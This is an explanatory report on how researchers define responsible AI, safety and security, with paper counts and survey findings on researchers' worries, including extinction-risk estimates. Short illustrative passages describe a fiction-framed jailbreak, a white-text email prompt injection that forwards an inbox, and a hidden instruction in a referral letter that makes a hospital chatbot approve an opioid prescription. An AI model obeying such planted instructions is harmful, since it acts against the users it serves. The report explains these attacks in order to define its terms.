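# What machine-learning researchers mean by responsible AI, safety and security

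## The researchers, their conferences and the basic terms

Responsible AI, AI safety and AI security are three names for work meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Responsible AI is the broadest term and refers to efforts to make AI systems safe, fair and accountable, though people disagree about how much it includes. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm; some definitions cover only accidents, while others cover every kind of harm. AI security is the protection of AI systems, and sometimes of society, against people who intend to do damage. AI ethics covers research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. Researchers, governments and companies often use these terms to mean different things.

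In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries shape what its members read, whom they work with and which of them the public treats as experts. If biased hiring software falls outside "AI safety", the people who study it may not be invited when a government convenes safety experts.

### Who counts as an academic researcher

Machine learning is the part of AI in which computers learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on it, so O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, built a list for their survey from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication. They counted the 165,226 people who had written or co-written a paper in one of four AI categories between January 2020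 and February 2024, including scientists from other fields who only applied AI tools. Of the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in companies or government.

Many academic machine-learning researchers work with companies or for them, although the simplest reading would place these academics in that 77%. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked the affiliations on 58,687 papers about natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They found at least one company-affiliated author on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.68% of the papers had company-affiliated authors exclusively, so most papers with company authors were written jointly by university and company researchers. Some authors hold both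 university and company posts, which is a conflict of interest by the paper's definition even if it never affects a result. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the main association for language research did not require authors to declare such conflicts.

Other ways of counting give smaller numbers. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) found that 1,919 of 20,549 papers at two general AI conferences from 2010 to 2023, or about 9%, had both an academic and a company affiliation. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found that about 10% of papers at ten leading conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding. This figure is a minimum, since it leaves out any funding that authors did not mention.

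Dependence on company products is much more widespread. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 language-research papers and found that 47.8% of those published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A closed model runs on its owner's computers, and outsiders can send it questions but cannot inspect its internal workings. A third of these papers used at least one model that its owner had shut down by June 2026, so nobody outside those companies can run those experiments again.

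Few leading models come from universities. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 87 came from companies and one from a university, and developers did not release the training code for 80 of them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that using a closed model can undermine many kinds of scientific claim, and that researchers should justify the choice as they would any other part of their method. A university group testing the safety of a leading chatbot is testing a company's product under conditions the company sets. Research can also be only partly academic, since a university paper that defines safety may have a co-author whose employer sells the system.

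### Where they publish

Computer scientists present their newest work mainly at conferences, where other researchers review full papers before the organisers accept them. Four matter most for machine learning in general. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) often sets rules that the others later adopt in some form. ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) covers the same broad ground. ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) developed around neural networks, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. AAAI (the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) covers all of AI, including older branches such as planning and logic. These four and a fifth conference, IJCAI, published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley,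 Snelleman and colleagues, 2026).

Language research conferences include ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and EMNLP, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing. Bosten and Kleinberg found that 32% of ACL papers and 35% of EMNLP papers had a company affiliation.

Researchers present work on ethics at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, and at AIES, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. FAccT brings together computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists. SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, specialises in attacks on models and defences against those attacks. Large security conferences such as USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also publish this security work, alongside papers on phones, browsers and banking networks.

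### The technical words

Developers make a model by training it. They show it examples and adjust the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model, until its output comes close to what the examples call for. An email provider, for example, trains a spam filter on messages that users have marked as junk. Nobody writes down the rule the filter learns, so its mistakes are hard to foresee. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that aircraft builders can show that the chance of failure is extremely low, while machine learning has no comparable guarantee.

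A language model learns from text to predict what comes next. The suggested words above a phone's keyboard come from a small one. A chatbot runs on a large one, which its developers have trained further to answer questions and to refuse some requests. An AI agent is a model with tools and permission to act. If asked for a train ticket to Leeds on Friday, it searches the timetable, picks a train and pays. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the one behind the paid version of a leading chatbot. Models lose this label quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is, although it tops Dong and colleagues' count of closed models in language research, with 6,513 papers.

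Alignment means making a system pursue the goals and values its developers or users intend. A satnav can follow a lorry driver's request for the quickest route and still fail to do what the driver intended, by choosing a lane too narrow for the lorry.

Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Before a bank opens a chatbot to customers, its staff might spend a day trying to get it to promise free loans. The testers need a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The bank's attacker might be a customer who has a grudge against the bank, can only type messages to the chatbot and has no inside knowledge.

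Researchers often discuss two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. For example, if a model won't explain how to pick a neighbour's lock, the user might ask for a scene in a novel where a burglar explains it. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. An assistant that sorts a person's email might open a message with a line in white text telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop of mostly academic researchers for the US National Science Foundation, puts both attacks in one category. The difference matters when assigning blame, though, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim of a prompt injection.

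### Four kinds of evidence

No study appears to have asked machine-learning researchers to define responsible AI, AI safety and AI security. Several come near.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about the value of research with human participants. Anyone who said they worked in the area could take part, so respondents applied their own idea of safety and ethics without having to state it. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) gave 98 AI researchers the chance to write a definition, but of "AI" rather than safety or ethics. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021) reports "various perceptions on the meaning of responsible AI" among its interviewees, one of whom took the question to be what happens when a drone's remote pilot flicks the off switch and the drone does not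 react.

A working group at the National Science Foundation workshop tried to define safety but could not agree on one definition. Some participants tied safety to the state of the machine (a small drone does not hit the ceiling), some to its resistance to attackers, and some to the people who deal with it. Many participants came from control engineering and software verification, so their answers may not reflect how common each view is in machine learning at large. When interviewers for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) raised "AI safety", software developers talked instead about invented facts, privacy leaks, bias and unreliable output.

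People in the field know that the vocabulary is loose. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 company leaders, officials and other experts, lists "harmonized terminology" among the foundations still to be built. Until someone asks researchers directly what they mean, readers have to infer it from the definitions in their papers, surveys and interviews on related subjects, conference rules, and counts of what they publish.

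Definitions are useful because they are exact. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes", which excludes deliberate attacks. CSET limits AI safety to technical solutions, so it leaves out training the people who operate a system. But a definition doesn't show how many other researchers share it, or whether its own author follows it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people believe they are using (the "manifest" concept) from the one that determines how they apply the word in practice (the "operative" concept). They argue that many safety researchers would agree that their field is about preventing harm from AI, but still treat work on bias or privacy as marginal to it.

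Surveys reach researchers who never write a definition of AI safety, but the large ones have tended to supply the definition themselves. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and 68% of respondents wanted the field to have higher priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) described it as research aimed mainly at minimising risk, included policy work on spreading AI's benefits among the examples, and found that 70% wanted more priority. The similar figures are not evidence of a steady consensus, because respondents were endorsing different things, and neither survey measured what they would have called "safety" unprompted.

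The people who take part may also be unrepresentative. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to their survey and analysed answers from about 4% of them; the 7.6% response rate they report includes every survey that somebody started. Interviews allow follow-up questions but involve far fewer people, and Bo and colleagues warn that their interviewees probably already had an interest in research with human participants.

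Conference rules are public and dated, and authors must follow them to get published. They show what organisers think researchers should do, which may differ from what researchers believe or do. Most of the conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied had introduced checklists asking authors to document their experiments. The study compared trends in documentation before and after the checklists, for seven items at five conferences. Documentation improved faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, no better than chance, and it had already been improving for years. The checklists concern repeatable experiments, not ethics, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating any required statement as a sign of conviction.

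Publication counts record what researchers spend their time on, which is harder to fake than an opinion, but they depend heavily on what is counted. The figures above for company involvement in AI research were about 9% for mixed author teams, 10% for acknowledged funding, 28% for any company author and 48% for use of a company's model, though the papers also came from different conferences and years. Counts of "safety" papers have the same problem, because someone must first decide what safety is. The choice of sources matters as much. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed work, found "a vast array of concrete safety work" on present-day systems. A review of that kind will miss much of what companies write because, as Gnewuch and Ruas note, firms such as OpenAI publish mostly through their own channels.

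### A hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions and handle repeat prescriptions. The chatbot runs on a language model that the hospital rents from a company, and in its first month four things go wrong. It tells a man with chest pain to take an antacid and wait until morning. It asks patients who write in fluent English careful follow-up questions, but sends those who write in broken English a general leaflet. It shows one woman another patient's test results. And an attacker uploads a referral letter containing hidden instructions that make the chatbot approve an opioid prescription.

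Researchers would disagree about which of these four problems belong to responsible AI, which to safety and which to security. The simplest division, which many of them would reject, calls the bad advice a safety problem, the unequal treatment a responsible AI problem, and the forged prescription and the test results security problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety covers research on preventing any of the four, because each is a harm from an AI system. The definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* depends on intent, so it would make the forged prescription a security problem. *Science of Safe AI* counts resistance to attackers as one type of safety and lists patient privacy among the safety concerns of medical AI. A hospital manager could reasonably file all four under responsible AI. The test results may be the hardest to classify, because confidentiality is one of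 the oldest concerns of computer security and privacy is a standard topic in AI ethics. The woman looking at a stranger's blood count also cannot tell whether somebody broke in or the model made a mistake.

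## What research papers mean by responsible AI

Researchers often use "responsible AI" to mean a checklist of properties that a system should have, as the hospital manager does when filing all four of the chatbot's failures under the term. They also use it to mean an area of research, or a duty of the people who build and study AI. A paper can count as responsible AI in one sense but not in another, so a published count of such papers depends on which sense was used.

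### A checklist, an umbrella and a duty

The 2026 edition of the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford HAI, has a responsible AI checklist with 14 entries in three layers. The first layer lists nine things a system should achieve: reliable performance, privacy, care of data, fairness, transparency, explainability, respect for people's own choices, low environmental impact and factual accuracy. The other two layers are risk control, which covers security, safety and robustness, and governance, which covers accountability and human oversight. Each entry has a definition and an example. The checklist defines fairness as protecting civil rights and preventing "unjustified discrimination" against individuals or groups, and its example is a bank that compares its credit-scoring model's approvals and errors across groups of customers.

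The same chapter defines responsible AI as a whole differently, as "practices and governance mechanisms" for making systems safe, fair and beneficial and ensuring they perform as intended. Practices are things people do, and they don't determine whether a model is fair. For example, a bank can audit its model every month and still have an unfair one.

Some researchers use responsible AI as an umbrella term to classify research rather than systems. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) use it for design that prioritizes preventing harm and the good of society. It covers work on transparency, explainability, fairness, accountability, human oversight and privacy. They treat AI governance, the study of how institutions and policies shape the technology, as a separate area of research, whereas Stanford HAI makes it a layer of responsible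 AI. Some researchers use the term more broadly. They want people who study AI ethics and people who study AI safety to work together, because both groups worry about opaque systems, results that nobody can reproduce and weak governance, and they call this joint effort responsible AI.

The idea of responsibility as a duty is older than most of this research. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, trace it to "responsible research and innovation", a line of thought about how scientists and inventors should treat the public. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe stressed in 2012 that innovations have consequences nobody can predict. They also proposed a framework under which innovators anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on it, engage with other people and act on what they learn. Brundage applied the approach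 to AI in 2016, arguing that its designers should balance social impacts and involve the public in dialogue. These are duties of the people who develop AI rather than properties of the system, so a team that builds a perfectly fair hiring tool without speaking to a single jobseeker has still neglected the duty to engage.

Many machine-learning researchers began studying responsible AI only after AI systems had started to embarrass the companies that built them. Septiandri and colleagues begin their data in 2015, when the new generation of neural networks was first having large effects outside the laboratory. That year Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas, and in 2016 Twitter users got a Microsoft chatbot to produce racist abuse in less than a day. The paper dates the start of the two specialist conferences, AIES and FAccT, to 2017 and 2018.

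The checklist comes instead from policy and standards documents. Every reference document that Stanford HAI gives for its 14 entries comes from a government, an international body or a standards organisation. Examples include the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and a framework from the US standards agency. Academic papers that open with a list of such properties often borrow from official documents like these.

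### How Stanford counts the papers

The AI Index team counts responsible AI papers at six conferences: AAAI, ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS, FAccT and AIES. For the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025), the team collected papers that contained keywords for four subjects. People then checked by hand that each paper fit its subject, and a paper could belong to more than one. The 2026 edition also uses keywords to count papers at the same six conferences, and it repeats the earlier yearly totals.

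| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 213 | 186 | 248 |
| All responsible AI papers, each counted once | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

The total has more than quadrupled from 329 in 2019, but the conferences have also grown greatly. Stanford HAI finds that responsible AI makes up only about 8% of the papers at each of the four general conferences, a proportion it calls flat since 2019. The share at individual conferences varies widely from year to year. Between 2023 and 2024, it fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. Researchers' interests probably do not change that fast, so some of the movement may come from changes in wording that the keywords catch or miss.

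"Security and safety" is now the largest subject. Stanford HAI also calls it the fastest growing, which is true by number of papers (up 120 in 2025), but privacy grew faster in percentage terms, by 33% against 23%. A bigger difficulty is that the search terms only partly match the subject's definition. Reuel's definition covers threats to a system's integrity, harm from misuse, unreliability and the management of systems on which lives depend. The search list is headed only "Security", and most of its 15 terms concern attackers or crime, such as "adversarial attack", "cybersecurity", "threat detection" and "red teaming". The list includes "safety" but not "alignment", so a paper on alignment is counted only if it also contains one of the listed terms. It also includes "fraud detection", which can bring in papers about using AI to fight crime, such as a bank spotting stolen cards, rather than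 protecting AI from criminals. The hand check may remove some of these papers.

The paper count still combines safety and security, so the published figures don't show whether the near-doubling between 2023 and 2024 came from safety, security or both. The 2026 checklist has a separate entry for each, but the entries overlap. The example for safety is an industrial control system whose owners test it with simulated attacks as well as sensor failures.

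The count also misses a good deal of relevant work. Only 67% of the papers at FAccT in 2025 and 55% of those at AIES qualified as responsible AI, although Septiandri and colleagues describe these as the two main conferences dedicated to it. This is probably because the count has only four categories, with none for accountability, human oversight or environmental impact, which are all on the checklist. The conferences may also accept many papers on unrelated subjects. The count also leaves out some conferences that publish relevant work. Reuel notes that the privacy figures are probably too low because some privacy research appears elsewhere, for example at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The count must also miss some research on attacks on models for this reason, as well as research on biased language that goes to ACL or EMNLP.

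### A count without safety

Septiandri and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs wanted to know which responsible AI research ends up in patents and public code. To find that research among 174,705 papers from 2015 to 2022, they took terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, which lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system. They removed terms they thought too general, added others, and ended with 25 keywords.

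The researchers used a language model to turn every abstract and every keyword into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. They scored each pairing of an abstract and a keyword by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. They then matched each paper to its closest keyword and kept the papers with scores in the top 1%. An abstract about lenders who treat applicants differently by race could therefore qualify under "fairness" without containing the word.

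The final collection has 1,747 papers, 1% of 174,705. The cut-off determined that number, so it is not an estimate of how much responsible AI research exists. Septiandri and colleagues considered a 5% cut-off but chose 1% because they would rather miss relevant papers than include irrelevant ones, which is reasonable for a study of patents.

They removed the words "safety", "security", "robustness", "resilience" and "reliability" because AI researchers use them about almost anything. That is a fair reason, since a paper on recognising handwriting may well describe its method as robust. But in the resulting collection, responsible AI means fairness (557 papers), privacy (538), accountability (318), explainability (219) and sustainability (115). Stanford HAI's largest subject, which accounted for 42% of its papers in 2025, has no counterpart in the collection. Seven of the 25 keywords, such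 as "carbon footprint" and "energy consumption", concern sustainability, which is not a category in Stanford HAI's paper count.

Fairness, privacy and explainability appear in both counts and in the description by Markus and colleagues. These three are the agreed core of the term in research papers. The lists differ on safety and security.

### Who writes them

Universities produce more of this research than companies do, but a few companies are close behind the leading universities. Carnegie Mellon University had the most papers in Septiandri and colleagues' collection, with 32, and Google had 31. Amazon and Google were among the top institutions for accountability.

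The figures by country are less reliable. Stanford HAI counts 812 responsible AI papers from China and 394 from the United States in 2025. For 2024, it counts 322 from China and 788 from the United States, while Reuel counts 268 and 669 from the same total of 1,278 papers. Neither edition explains the difference. China may well have overtaken the United States, but these figures are weak evidence for the size of the change, because the two editions differ by 119 papers on the United States in 2024.

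Markus and colleagues collected 101,919 papers that researchers had posted on arXiv between 2014 and 2024 under artificial intelligence, computer vision, language, and computers and society. They asked which academic disciplines the authors came from, and measured "societal orientation", which is wider than responsible AI. It includes ethical values such as fairness, safety and privacy, and public issues such as misinformation, climate change and health.

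Two assistants labelled about 1,000 sentences as societal or not, and the researchers trained a program on those labels. The program matched the human labels on 94% of sentences that were not in its training data. The researchers then used it to classify the sentences in every paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, as far as the software could extract them. As a second measure, they used a language model to write out each paper's main research question and classified that with the same program. Markus and colleagues counted an author as a computer scientist if at least 90% of their earlier publications were in computing or engineering.

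By the second measure, 12% of the papers had a societal question at their centre. The figure was 8% for teams of computer scientists alone and 35% for teams that included someone from the social sciences or humanities but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine. Teams of computer scientists alone still produce most of this work because they write far more papers, and their share has grown. They wrote 49% of all the societal sentences in 2014 and 71% in 2024. Over the same period, the share written by teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, partly because those teams also wrote a shrinking share of the papers.

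Several features of the method weaken the result. Markus and colleagues told their assistants to count a sentence as societal even if it mentioned a societal topic only briefly, such as the use of political tweets as data. Medical imaging was among the three most common topics, so a paper on finding tumours in scans could qualify without mentioning fairness or privacy. The method also counts a researcher who has spent a whole career on discrimination as a computer scientist if all of that work appeared at computing conferences. Markus and colleagues accept that part of the trend may be the growth of computational social science, a hybrid field whose members their method would classify as computer scientists. They also chose arXiv because it captures the technical community, so the study cannot show that lawyers and philosophers are writing less about AI in their own journals.

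Still, the direction within technical research is clear enough, and it may help explain why checklists are popular. A computer scientist can test a model for a property in an afternoon, while a public dialogue takes longer and needs skills that few computing courses teach.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a researcher writes a paper on which parts of a small language model do addition. The paper has a good chance of being counted as transparency research, because "interpretability" is one of Reuel's search words for that topic. But it fits the accompanying definition badly. The definition requires reasons "understandable to its users and stakeholders", and a diagram of the model's arithmetic would not explain anything to a hospital patient. Whether the paper belongs in responsible AI depends on its purpose. It is safety research if the researcher hopes to learn how to catch a model that deceives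 people, but it is hard to see what makes it responsible AI if the researcher is just curious about addition.

Many privacy proofs concern differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that nobody can learn much about one person from the results of an analysis. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. These proofs should qualify as responsible AI research in either count, because Reuel's list includes "differential privacy" and Septiandri and colleagues' list includes "privacy". But Stanford HAI's 2026 definition of privacy also requires informed consent and control over personal data, which a proof doesn't provide. A company could meet the mathematical guarantee while training a model on messages its customers never agreed to share.

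A paper that presents a new chatbot jailbreak matches several of Reuel's search words, but Septiandri and colleagues have no keyword for it and would count it only if its abstract came close to privacy or accountability. Such a paper does not fit the checklist well, because publishing an attack gives no system a desirable property and may leave some systems worse off until their developers respond. It fits the umbrella easily, because developers cannot fix a weakness they do not know about. People who think of responsibility as a duty would want to know whether the authors warned the company before they published, which no keyword search can reveal.

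A study of the electricity needed to train a model reverses that pattern. Septiandri and colleagues would include it. Stanford HAI lists environmental sustainability on its 2026 checklist, with the example of a company that measures the energy and water its training runs consume, but none of the four subjects it counts covers the topic. A definition that combines ethics and safety might also exclude the study, since the damage comes from power stations and not from the model's actions or outputs. Of the four cases, this one most clearly involves a duty, because the researchers' own experiments use the electricity.

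### Is the term too wide to be useful?

The term "responsible AI" covers arithmetic circuits, privacy theorems, jailbreaks and electricity costs, so it seems to tell a reader very little. Two teams collected responsible AI papers, and one deliberately excluded the largest category in the other's collection. Such a broad term also hides conflicts between the properties it covers. Stanford HAI reports recent studies in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy. When two properties conflict, calling one system "more responsible" than another has no clear meaning until somebody says which property matters more.

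Defenders of the term can answer that a broad name lets separate groups share conferences, reviewers and research money that none of them could secure alone. A lawyer who studies discrimination and a mathematician who proves privacy theorems have few other reasons to attend the same meeting, and they would need each other to notice a conflict between fairness and privacy. There is a little evidence that the groups do mix. Septiandri and colleagues found that the responsible AI papers behind patents and public code tended to cite unusual combinations of sources, such as a machine-learning conference alongside a computer security symposium. The shrinking role of social scientists in Markus and colleagues' data suggests the opposite. Neither study tested whether the shared name makes any difference.

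"Responsible AI" is a good term for a conference programme or a funding call, where its vagueness does little harm and may attract people who would otherwise stay away. It doesn't help anyone measure the field, because a figure such as 1,521 papers means little without the list of search words that produced it.

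## What researchers tell surveys about harm and responsibility

Survey results depend on question wording as much as paper counts depend on search terms. When AI researchers could answer in their own words, nearly a quarter said their main worry was people misusing AI or using it carelessly. Hardly any gave answers that fell under "safety" or "security". When a different team asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, the median answer was 5%.

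### Who answered the London survey

The open question comes from O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, who believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They ran it from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They picked people at random from their list of arXiv authors, emailed each an invitation and two reminders, and offered no payment. People started 7,595 surveys and finished 5,318, or 5.3% of the number invited. The team analysed the 4,260 completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form.

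Of these respondents, 81% were men and 71% had PhDs. A quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The Chinese share looks low for a country that publishes so much AI research, and the survey was available only in English.

### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The team got 3,718 written answers to this question. They first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and read the answers themselves. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned up to three to each answer. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer as the main person categorising the answers, and accepts that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The team does not report checking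 whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

| Category | Share of answers | What the team put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human workers |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair results |
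| Privacy | 4.0% | Exposure or exploitation of private information |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Security | 1.2% | Security risks that AI creates or exposes |

No single worry dominates. More researchers named hype (5.1%) than existential risk. Another 1.4% said they had no worries, including one who gave the reason that AI is "just a software".

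The figure for security is low mainly because of how the team drew its categories. Many people use AI security to mean protecting society against anyone who uses AI to do harm, which would include malicious use, fraud (0.9%) and manipulation (1.9%). Adding these to the answers coded as security gives 14.6%, about twelve times the share coded as security alone, though the true total is probably a little lower because one answer could count in several categories. Some of the misinformation answers would also qualify, if the respondent was thinking of deliberate propaganda. The 1.2% coded as security is closer to the narrower sense of protecting the AI system itself from attack, for example by the forger who hid instructions in the hospital chatbot's referral letter.

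The 1.6% for "safety" does not measure how many researchers care about safety, because that category was for vague answers, and answers that named a specific danger were counted elsewhere. Adding existential risk, alignment and control, human disempowerment (1.0%) and worries about superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) brings the total to at most 12%. A reader who thinks of safety as preventing disasters caused by advanced AI could fairly quote that figure instead of O'Donovan and colleagues' 3%. They present the 3% as a corrective to the long-term, speculative focus of "AI safety", but many safety researchers use the term more broadly.

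Bad or careless use still ranks first under either grouping. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use appear in nearly 25% of the answers. But the line between malicious use and misuse is blurred. The team defines misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, yet its sample answer describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malicious use. Karanam notes that few respondents described a specific case, and that policy documents also often mention misuse without defining it. A researcher who writes only "misuse" might be thinking of a terrorist or of a student who trusts a chatbot's made-up references, and most people would call only the terrorist a security problem.

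### Which researchers worry about what

Some of the widest differences were between respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable and those who did not. The term usually refers to AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, though the team did not define it. About half of the respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype, which leads people to believe too much in the technology, was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

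Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%) and agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Company researchers were more likely than others to worry about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%). Almost none of them named the environment, compared with 2% of researchers in universities and research organisations. Company researchers were also more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. But according to Karanam, the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in universities and industry.

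Small gaps such as the one on jobs could be due to chance. The team counted a difference as significant if it had less than a 5% chance of arising by luck. Comparing 51 categories across five characteristics gives 255 possible tests, and about 13 would come out significant by luck even if no real differences existed. The gap between AGI believers and doubters over hype is much too wide to be due to luck.

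### A 5% chance of extinction

The best-known figure for researchers' fears comes from an October 2023 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the results for three versions of a question about extinction, each put to a different random group of participants.

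Respondents to the main version estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. Respondents to a second version estimated the likelihood of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median was 10%, and 51% gave at least that. A third version limited the main question to the next 100 years. Its median was 5%, and 41% gave 10% or more.

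The median answer to the second version was twice as high, which is odd. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The higher median may come from people's tendency to answer in round numbers. Once slightly more than half of them say 10% or more, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. A difference of four percentage points between two groups of respondents was enough to cause that jump, so the gap between the medians means little.

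Answers varied widely. A minority gave much higher numbers, which pulled the mean for the main version up to 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at that event, held at Harvard University, answered a similar question beforehand with a mean of 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, and these figures depend heavily on who is answering.

### How both results can be right

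The 3.4% figure is the share of respondents who mentioned extinction or a similar catastrophe when asked about their greatest worry, while the 5% figure is the median of the probabilities respondents gave. Newspaper readers could easily take the two as rival measurements of the same thing.

A group of 100 researchers might all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and that it is already filling the internet with misinformation. Asked for their greatest worry, all 100 might name misinformation, and none would name extinction. Asked for the probability of extinction, the same people would give a median answer of 5%. These answers are consistent, because asking for the greatest worry doesn't show how seriously people take other risks, and a probability estimate doesn't show how much they worry about the outcome.

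Prompting also affects the answers. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind, while a question that mentions extinction makes everybody consider it. This effect can be large, as the London survey shows. Only 1.2% of its written answers came under security, but when respondents ticked the negative impacts that applied from a list, cybercrime was in the top three, alongside disinformation and the use of data without consent.

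Grace's team got results closer to the London survey's when they asked a more similar question. They asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, and then dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, both at 73%. Scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals ranked lower, although more than 30% of respondents thought even the lowest-ranked scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern. Judging by both surveys, researchers worry most about what people will do with AI, and many also think a catastrophe is possible.

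A sceptic could argue that nobody who really believed in a 5% chance of human extinction would name deepfakes first. One possible explanation is that people worry more about risks that are close and visible, and the main extinction question had no deadline. Many respondents may also have little confidence in the 5% figure. Of those asked, 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, which is hard to reconcile with a firm belief in a 5% chance of disaster. Most respondents also said that the problem of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals was very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

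The form of the question may also inflate the numbers. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that a group of people gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this explains her result, since someone who meant a tiny chance could have entered 0% or 1%. That is a reasonable reply to the idea that "5%" means one in a million, but the safest reading is still that a typical researcher does not rule out catastrophe and has no precise idea of how likely it is.

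### The argument over method

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that Grace's survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, that asking for probabilities reveals little about how unsure or divided researchers are, and that the survey excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk.

The first complaint is fair as a warning to readers, and Grace's paper includes the same warning, describing its respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The second applies to the headline figure but less to the paper, which shows how widely the answers varied. The third seems too strong. Respondents rated concerns about inequality, bias and authoritarian control, and half of those who answered an extinction question had seen these everyday risks before any mention of extinction.

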